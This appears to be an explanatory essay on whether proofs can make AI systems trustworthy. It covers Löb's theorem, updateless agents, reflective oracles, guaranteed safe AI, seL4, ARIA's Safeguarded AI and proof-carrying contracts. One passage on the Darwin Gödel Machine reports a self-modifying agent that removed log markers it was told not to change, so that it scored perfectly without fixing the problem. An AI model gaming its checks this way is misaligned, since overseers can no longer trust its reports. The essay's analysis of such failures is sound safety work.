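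Agents that trust their future selves without a reason have the opposite problem. Demski and Garrabrant write that such agents tend to be consistent but may put off tasks forever, which they call the procrastination paradox. Suppose the controller's goal is that somebody inspects the levee at some point. Each evening it reasons that tomorrow's controller has the same goal and will make sure the inspection happens, so it doesn't need to act tonight. As a result, nobody ever inspects the levee.

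*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. The original agent then only has to accept or reject particular conclusions, rather than affirm in advance every judgement the successor might make. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. But the original agent remains in charge of every action, so the system can't act faster than the original agent can approve the successor's conclusions.

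Another approach is to change the logic so that Löb's proof fails. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that never believe a contradiction but do not always know whether they know something. This blocks step 2 of the proof of Löb's theorem, which moves from "S is provable" to "it is provable that S is provable". However, any agent whose beliefs are the theorems of a system like arithmetic satisfies step 2, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that arithmetic can describe. The approach therefore suits agents whose beliefs are not just the theorems of such a system. Removing the obstacle to trust also does not by itself prove that a successor is trustworthy.

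An agent could also rely on estimates instead of proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a "heuristic estimator", which revises its estimate of a quantity as it receives more arguments. These arguments need not be full proofs. Such an estimator would trust itself if an argument that a good argument for X exists were enough to raise its estimate of X. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out, because a later argument can always reverse an estimate. The paper calls this kind of self-trust plausible but doesn't prove that it is possible, and an agent relying on it would have to accept some chance that its successor's reasoning is wrong.

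### Trust without proof

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, though they call their results mathematical sketches. They say an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

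Ordinary expected-utility maximisers often want to modify themselves. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. If it foresaw this before the toss, it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

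Demski and colleagues therefore use updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai in 2009, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before seeing any evidence. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. If the agent's reward depends only on its outward behaviour, then for every policy that involves self-modification, there is an equally valuable policy that produces the same behaviour without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. This proof is almost immediate, but it requires the agent to plan its response to every possible observation in advance, which leaves no decisions for a later self to make.

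In the other version, the agent chooses one response at a time, and its expectations about its other choices can lead it to a worse result. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth $4.50 and pressing green only $1. Such an agent would gladly rewrite itself to press green both times. Demski and colleagues first prove their result by assuming that such situations never arise, which they admit is "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

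Their final theorem replaces it with more detailed premises. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent knows that it will follow its decision rule, but not what the rule will recommend. Its estimate of how well its future choice will turn out must be at least as high as it would be if the agent knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is.

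Retraining a neural network usually changes its responses to very many inputs at once, so the theorem applies to almost none of the changes developers make to real systems. Demski and colleagues expect the restriction to one response can be relaxed. They would like to base a more realistic theory on logical induction, but an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

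Trust in this sense is also unrelated to whether the agent is beneficial. The expected values come from the agent's own beliefs and utility function, so an agent with a sign error in its reward function would have no more reason to change itself.

### Replacing proof with tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but drops the proofs. It starts with a simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent rewrites the scaffold but not the language model.

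In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A language model analyses the parent's failures and proposes an improvement, and the parent then edits a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with mediocre scores stay in the archive too, because they sometimes have much better descendants.

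Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves included better editing tools and the ability to generate several solutions and compare them. Some of the gains carried over to other language models. Versions of the system without the archive, or without the ability to improve the agent that makes the changes, did worse.

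These are large gains, and a machine that had to wait for proofs would probably have made none of them. But a benchmark score is a much weaker reason for a change than a target theorem. The theorem compares the total utility of switching and not switching, including the effects on all later changes, while the score measures success on a sample of tasks. Suppose one agent solves 50% of such tasks in the long run and a modified version solves 48%. If both are tested on 200 tasks and their errors are independent, the modified version will score higher about a third of the time. The optimizer's curse also applies, because the system reports the best agent from a large archive.

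A self-modifying agent can also change what the test measures. Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, and they detected such claims with special markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which it had been told not to change, without solving the underlying problem. The researchers noticed because they could read the history of changes. They ran the system in an isolated environment under human supervision, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee anything about the next rewrite.

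Verifying this system may be no easier than verifying a retrained network, even though only ordinary code changes. Much of that code determines which text the language model receives and how its replies are used. A proof that the new scaffold is better than the old one would therefore need a specification of how the model responds to the new text, which nobody has.

### An oracle that answers questions about itself

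Agents can avoid some of these paradoxes if they can predict at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced "reflective oracles" in 2015. An oracle is a mathematical device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Each question is whether a program M outputs 1 with probability greater than a number p. M may toss coins and call the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

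Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above 0.5, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, it would be wrong because the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, it would be wrong because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, where the rules allow a random answer. Random answers also solve the problem of the levee whose forecast had no consistent value. If people bring sandbags whenever the oracle says that the risk of a break is above 0.2, the oracle can say so two thirds of the time, and the risk is then exactly 0.2.

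Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle satisfies all these conditions for every program at once. Many such oracles exist, and they can give different answers. For example, if a program outputs 1 exactly when the oracle predicts that it will, both yes and no are correct answers.

An ordinary oracle for the halting problem can answer questions about ordinary programs but not about programs that use the oracle, so predicting each kind of machine requires a more powerful one. A reflective oracle avoids this hierarchy, and agents that use it can model each other as equals. If two of them play rock-paper-scissors, their predictions settle on a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. But the rules of a game specify a payoff for each combination of moves, so these agents never have to work out what taking the $10 would lead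 to. Demski and Garrabrant note that the agents also have unlimited processing power.

### Agents that learn about each other

Reflective oracles help with a question that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. A Bayesian player learns to predict its opponents if its prior gives some weight to their actual strategies, a condition known as a "grain of truth". This is the game-theory version of realizability, and it is hard to satisfy. If each player's prior covers every computable strategy, the best response to that prior is not computable, so when both players respond optimally, neither player's prior includes the other's strategy.

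Building on earlier work by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and colleagues published a general solution in 2025. Their class contains every strategy that a program with access to a reflective oracle can follow. To respond optimally, a player must compare the expected values of its actions, which it can do by querying the oracle about programs of the same kind. The best response is therefore also in the class.

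They prove that players with suitable priors over this class converge towards equilibrium in a known repeated game. For unknown games, they consider Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability and acts on it for a while. In any computable multi-player environment, players who use this method converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy.

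The strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to the right answer, but we can't generally tell when they are close enough. The result therefore shows that a consistent set of mutual beliefs exists and that we can approach it, but it doesn't guarantee that a system will reach it in an hour of computing. It also doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium is a good one. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.

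*Embedded universal predictive intelligence*, which Alexander Meulemans and colleagues published later in 2025, describes an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, whereas AIXI predicts only percepts and chooses actions separately. The agent uses a single Bayesian mixture over the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so it is uncertain about its own future behaviour and learns about it from experience. It can then use its own choice as evidence about others that run similar algorithms.

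Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. If an agent believes the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability r, its expected score is 3r for cooperating and r + 5(1 − r) for defecting. Cooperating is better when r is above 5/7, or about 71%. Meulemans and colleagues show that agents who reason this way can reach forms of cooperation that are impossible for agents who treat their own choice as independent of everyone else's. They also prove that idealised versions of these agents, starting from a prior like AIXI's, can make consistent predictions about each other, including predictions about each other's predictions, and so on without limit.

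The model choosing between two boxes went wrong by treating its own action as evidence. Doing so is reasonable for an agent playing against a copy of itself, because the same code produces both choices. In practice, an agent would have to learn which situation it is in. If the reservoir controller wrongly believes that its decision to hold the water reflects what the old operators saw on their radar, consistent self-prediction will not correct that belief.

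This framework resembles a language model more closely than most of the theory in this area does, because a language model also predicts sequences that may include its own outputs. But the theorems concern an exact Bayesian mixture over an enormous class of programs, while a trained network has finite data and computing power. Nobody knows how far the network's predictions are from the mixture's, and neither of these 2025 papers bounds the difference.

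## From the mathematical model to the world

Designers can leave a trained network unanalysed and check what it proposes to do, instead of proving that it resembles an ideal agent. The check still requires a mathematical model of the proposal's consequences, and no proof can show that the model fits the world.

### Checking plans from an untrusted network

Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. Without a world model, a verifier can only prove properties that relate inputs to outputs, such as "the gate opens when the gauge reads high". People care more about outcomes, such as whether the levee holds.

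Suppose the lake stands at 30 metres and the levee fails above 32. In the world model, the river raises the lake by at most 0.4 metres each evening, and an open gate lowers it by 0.5. The specification requires the lake to stay at or below 32 metres for the next seven evenings. A large, unverified neural network outputs a plan to hold the water for three evenings and release it for four. The verifier calculates that the lake will be at most 31.2 metres after three evenings and will then fall by at least 0.1 metres each evening, so it accepts the plan. It would reject a plan to hold the water for six evenings, because the lake could reach 32.4 metres.

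The verifier can also check a whole controller. Suppose the network writes a short program that releases water whenever the lake is above 31.5 metres. The lake falls whenever it is above 31.5, and holding water for one evening from 31.5 or below raises it to 31.9 at most. A lake that starts at or below 31.9 metres therefore never rises above that level, however long the controller runs.

As with self-proving models, both proofs hold even if the network has a backdoor or a hidden objective. But such a network could favour plans that are safe only in the world model. Checking a plan is usually much easier than verifying the network. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are far simpler than a policy that plays chess well.

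They grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
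| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Tests with randomised content |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None needed; the specification holds in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using the system's internal states |
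| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Coverage of every input in the limit |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | A known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. But a high level in one column doesn't make up for a low level in another. A level-9 proof that uses a level-1 world model is a theorem about a learned simulator. A level-4 specification also introduces learned components. If a network decides what counts as an injured person, the guarantee depends on that network classifying people correctly.

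The specification has to be something a system can satisfy completely, so it can't be "keep as many people as possible as happy as possible". Once the lake is certain to stay below 32 metres, the system can't satisfy the specification any better by doing more. Specifications could also come from assistance games, with the difficulties already described.

### The burden on the world model

The example depends on the figure of 0.4 metres. If a warm spell melts the snow and the lake rises by 0.8 metres an evening, the approved plan takes it to 32.4 metres after three evenings and the levee fails, even though the proof contains no error.

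Suppose the figure comes from 30 years of records, in which the lake never rose faster. Those records cover about 10,950 evenings, so at 95% confidence they exclude only failure rates above about 3/10,950, or one evening in 3,650. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that the verifier has approved for n steps meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1/3,650, this bound is 99.8% for seven evenings but only 37% for ten years, even though the proof about the controller has no time limit.

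One suggestion is to run the system for a limited time and shut it down unless the verifier approves it again. This makes each proof easier, but if each weekly approval has about a 99.8% chance of holding, the chance that all 521 hold over ten years is about 37%. Renewing the approval helps only if someone has improved the model in the meantime.

The estimate of ε may also be too low because, as before, an agent can reach situations that are missing from the records. A controller whose objective is to supply water to the farms will keep the lake at the limit the model allows, near 31.9 metres.

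Designers could make the world model allow for more possibilities. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour, which is too complex for a model that is both accurate and understandable. The model can instead specify a set of things a person might do, and the verifier has to check them all. But if the reservoir's model allows the lake to rise by 0.8 metres an evening, the lake can still rise by 0.3 metres with the gate open and reach 32.1 metres after seven evenings. The verifier would then reject every seven-evening plan, including the safest one.

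A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system when they disagree. If the water is at 30 metres, a sudden rise of 0.8 metres would show that the model is wrong while there is still time to open the gate, but at 31.9 metres, water would already be coming over the levee by the time the monitor detected the error.

### What the proof of seL4 covers

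Such guarantees already exist for ordinary software. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, the operating-system core mentioned at the start, always behave as a formal specification requires. This implies, for example, that seL4 never crashes. The team spent about 20 person-years on the work. They assumed that the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors.

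The proof seems to have been worth the effort. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, that verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by red-teamers on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. The attacks were part of HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have hacked some formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip until electrical interference flips bits in a neighbouring row. A proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps its contents until a program changes them, so it doesn't apply to a machine where this is false.

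Sometimes the model leaves out a step. Researchers had proved that the procedure by which a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network keeps the encryption key secret. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device install the same key twice, which reset a counter and exposed some of the device's messages. The key itself remained secret, as proved, but the proof did not cover when a device installs it.

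In the same year, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together, and found 16 bugs. They traced the bugs to false assumptions, mostly about the boundary between the verified code and the unverified code around it.

These cases are evidence against relying on verification alone, but also evidence for using it, because engineers who know that the errors are probably in the premises have far fewer places to look. However, seL4 is an easier case than most in AI safety. Its developers could write down what an operating-system core should do, and they had a manual for its processor, but there is no manual for a physical environment such as a river.

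### The case for proofs with assumptions

Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, compares the aim with cryptography. Nobody has proved outright that common encryption methods are secure. For many of them, researchers have instead proved that anyone who could break the method could also solve a well-studied mathematical problem. Such a proof lets people trust a complicated system if they trust a few assumptions, which many people have tried and failed to refute.

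Assumptions about AI systems differ in kind from computational assumptions such as "No efficient program solves this problem." That claim is precise, anyone can try to refute it, and changes in the physical world don't affect whether it is true. An assumption about the environment, such as "The lake never rises by more than 0.4 metres in an evening," is also precise, but it can stop being true. An assumption about values, such as "This formula describes everything we mean by harm," isn't precise enough to test in the same way.

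Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want to deal with failures like Rowhammer by extending the proofs to the hardware. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe the proposal, engineers would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a proof from physics that it meets its specification and a protocol guaranteed to reveal tampering. They would then combine these into larger systems, whose proofs rely on the proofs of the parts. Someone would still have to establish that the chip in the machine matches the design in the proof.

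Some of the suggested applications need only a small world model. Examples are a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working after a fixed time or outside a permitted area. These would make it easier to stop an AI system that isn't beneficial, but they wouldn't show that a system is beneficial.

Dalrymple and colleagues also see political advantages. A regulator can challenge an assumption that a developer has written down. Countries or companies that distrust each other can check the same proof, much as nuclear treaties have depended on each side being able to verify what the other is doing. Once someone has written a good specification and world model, checking the next system should cost less, whereas developers have to repeat expensive tests for every new system.

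### The objection that the world has no rulebook

Critics answer that physics, chemistry and biology do not provide a complete set of symbolic rules for deriving what will happen. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the present state of the world, and nobody could collect it.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes this objection about biology. The speaker says that the function of about 40% of RNA is unknown, and that the proposals require the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Whether the objection holds depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a list of sequences, the proof concerns string comparison and requires no biology. They also suggest an AI system that verifies that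 a sequence's risk of harmful use is below some bound. That would require a model of how molecular structure causes disease, and here the objection seems right. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of the objection when they say that a perfect theory of physics would not tell us whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

The first of their three replies to the general objection is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one. This is right when the designers know what they are uncertain about, but the model with a limit of 0.4 metres did not include the possibility of a warm spell.

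They also argue that an AI system is dangerous mainly if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such a system is possible, an accurate enough world model must be possible too. The theorem about competent agents and world models partly supports this, because a competent agent's policy contains accurate information about its environment. But that information could be in a form that no person or verifier can read. It could also leave out facts that matter for safety, for example by covering how to empty the lake but not who lives downstream.

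Finally, they say that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks testing avoids the problem, but it doesn't show that the beliefs will be accurate enough to make a proof worth the effort.

Another objection in the talk is that verified software is welcome but cannot replace work on the safety of general AI systems, because anyone who built only verified tools would lose to competitors who built general systems. Supporters reply that AI will soon make attackers much more capable and proofs much easier to produce, so the slow spread of formal methods in the past is a poor guide to the future. Neither side can settle this by argument, but the claim that AI will make proofs easier to produce can now be tested.

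### Proofs written by machines

Finding a proof can be very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check one, so an untrusted AI system can search for it. One plan, which they credit to Christian Szegedy, would train two models together. The first translates mathematics from ordinary language into a formal one, and the second tries to prove the translated statements. Each proof that passes the checker provides more training data for both.

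In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that a proof checker also gives an AI system feedback that is much harder to exploit than a set of tests, because the program has to be correct in all cases. The self-modifying coding agent was able to get a perfect score by deleting the markers in its log because the test checked only for markers.

Translating ordinary language into formulas remains a weak point. If an AI system turns "the lake stays below 32 metres" into a formula with a limit of 320 metres, the proof will be easy to find and the checker will accept it. A person who reviews a hundred formulas a day may well miss the extra zero, and better provers will probably make such lapses of attention a bigger problem. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, and plans tools to help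 people audit both, for example by pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions.

### Safeguarded AI

Ammann directs the largest separately funded attempt to put the framework into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts its funding at £59 million. According to Ammann, the original 2024 plan was to show that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

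The programme has since changed course. In November 2025, Dalrymple, then its director, explained that ARIA had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the project. Frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this to software tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. It also cancelled the planned second phase of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely.

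One candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of the power grid, water systems or air traffic control. ARIA's 2026 funding call has one track for building and verifying security-critical components and another for attacking them, which is a sensible way to look for false premises. As of September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active theory projects and closed ones, including one led by Kosoy. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

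The project that ARIA describes in most detail concerns supplies of medicines. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of the industry's processes. This is useful groundwork for a world model, but it doesn't yet provide a guarantee about an AI system. Because of the change of plan, the programme will provide less evidence than its founders intended about whether guarantees for physical systems are possible. The change doesn't show that they are impossible, since ARIA's stated reasons were about speed and priorities.

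### Learning a world model that a verifier can use

If people can't write an accurate world model by hand, an agent might learn one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda for agents that learn a simplified model, estimate how much it differs from reality, and pass the model and the estimate to a verifier.

The error estimate connects the proof to the world. Suppose a warehouse delivery robot has a learned model in which the probability that it collides with someone during a 50-step trip is at most 1%. Suppose also that, at every step, the model's probability for any event is within 0.001 of the true one. The errors can add up to at most 50 × 0.001, or 5%, so the true probability of a collision is at most 6%.

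Delgrange acknowledges that current methods for estimating this error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or an environment that the agent has fully explored. In one example, the robot trains mainly in the central corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The robot has rarely been there and has never met the forklifts that use it, so its model predicts that the shortcut is safe. The verifier needs to mark the shortcut as uncertified, which requires an error estimate that rises where data are scarce. A low average error over the robot's past trips wouldn't provide that.

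One existing method keeps every model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them. It needs a lot of data and doesn't yet work in large environments. Delgrange also suggests that a language model could write world models as short programs when the robot meets something new, such as a blocked corridor. A verifier can check that a plan is safe in such a program, but the robot can find out whether the program describes the warehouse correctly only by driving through it.

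### A proof with every action

Agents that book travel or make payments act in a world that is easier to describe, because much of it consists of records. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes requiring such an agent to supply a proof with every action. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

In one example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The contract allows it to commit at most €2,000 including fees, to send the passport only to the consulate, and to book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock itself works out the statement the agent must prove, using the contract, a model of each tool and what the agent can see. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, no proof exists because the hotel has no recorded rating, so the Airlock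 rejects the booking. It also stops the agent from sending the passport in response to a fraudulent email. The Airlock cannot recognise fraud, but the contract allows the passport to go only to the consulate.

The main theorem states that the contract's constraints hold at every moment, no matter which agent makes the requests. The proof shows that the constraints hold when the contract starts, that each approved action preserves them in every case its model allows, and that the routine the Airlock runs between actions preserves them too. The theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the Airlock runs as described, and that the tool models cover everything the tools can do.

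So far this concerns only the Airlock's records. Ciliberto and colleagues need three more premises for a theorem about the world:

- Fidelity: the records remain a valid description of the world.
- Adequacy: if the records satisfy the contract, any world they validly describe is safe in the sense that the parties intended.
- Isolation: the agent has no way to act except through the Airlock.

For the budget, the records can contain an upper limit on each charge. Fidelity then means that actual spending never exceeds the total of these limits. The contract keeps that total at or below €2,000, so adequacy follows by arithmetic. If a hotel can add a fee beyond the limit, fidelity fails and the family may pay more than €2,000, even though every proof was correct.

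This is an unusually strong result for a system with a learned component, because none of the premises concerns the agent's reasoning or goals. The system still relies on an AI model for the hotel ratings. Both parties fix the model and its prompt when they sign, and the contract treats the resulting ratings as true. The theorem therefore guarantees a hotel with a recorded rating of 7, but whether the hotel is any good depends on the model that rated it.

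The approach also suits some tasks better than others. Blocking a payment leaves the budget intact, but the reservoir needs a safe default action whenever the Airlock blocks a gate movement. The theorem assumes that the routine between actions preserves the constraints without the agent, so the reservoir's routine would have to be a safe controller with its own proof.

### A theorem inside a safety case

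A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Dalrymple and colleagues call for safety cases that give quantitative guarantees, and they accept empirical evidence, theoretical arguments or both. Besides any proof, a safety case has to give reasons to believe the assumptions and to think that the property is the one that matters. For the seven-evening plan, it might contain the following:

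| Claim | Evidence | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The plan keeps the lake at or below 32 metres in the model | Proof | Negligible |
| The lake rises by at most 0.4 metres an evening | 30 years of records | 0.2% |
| The levee holds at 32 metres | Inspection and engineering calculations | 1% |
| The gate moves as commanded | Tests | 0.1% |

The last two probabilities are invented for the example. The chance that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of all the probabilities, about 1.3%, whether or not the failures are independent. Only the first claim has been proved, and a better proof would hardly change this figure, while a second inspection of the levee might halve it.

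Unlike a theorem, a safety case can be partly right. If someone finds a record of a faster rise in 1911, the engineers can lower the limit on the lake and recalculate. But the safety case's conclusion also depends on judgement, and people who want to deploy a system may judge generously. It helps to record who is responsible for each assumption, as Ciliberto and colleagues propose for contracts.

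Safety cases often rely on redundancy. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation, in which two components that each fail at most once in n cases fail together at most once in n² cases if their failures are independent. Suppose the forecaster and a separate learned monitor each miss one flood in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same flood about once in 10,000 floods. But if both networks learned from the same 30 years of records, and those records include no warm spell that melted the snow in a single night, both are likely to miss a flood caused by one.
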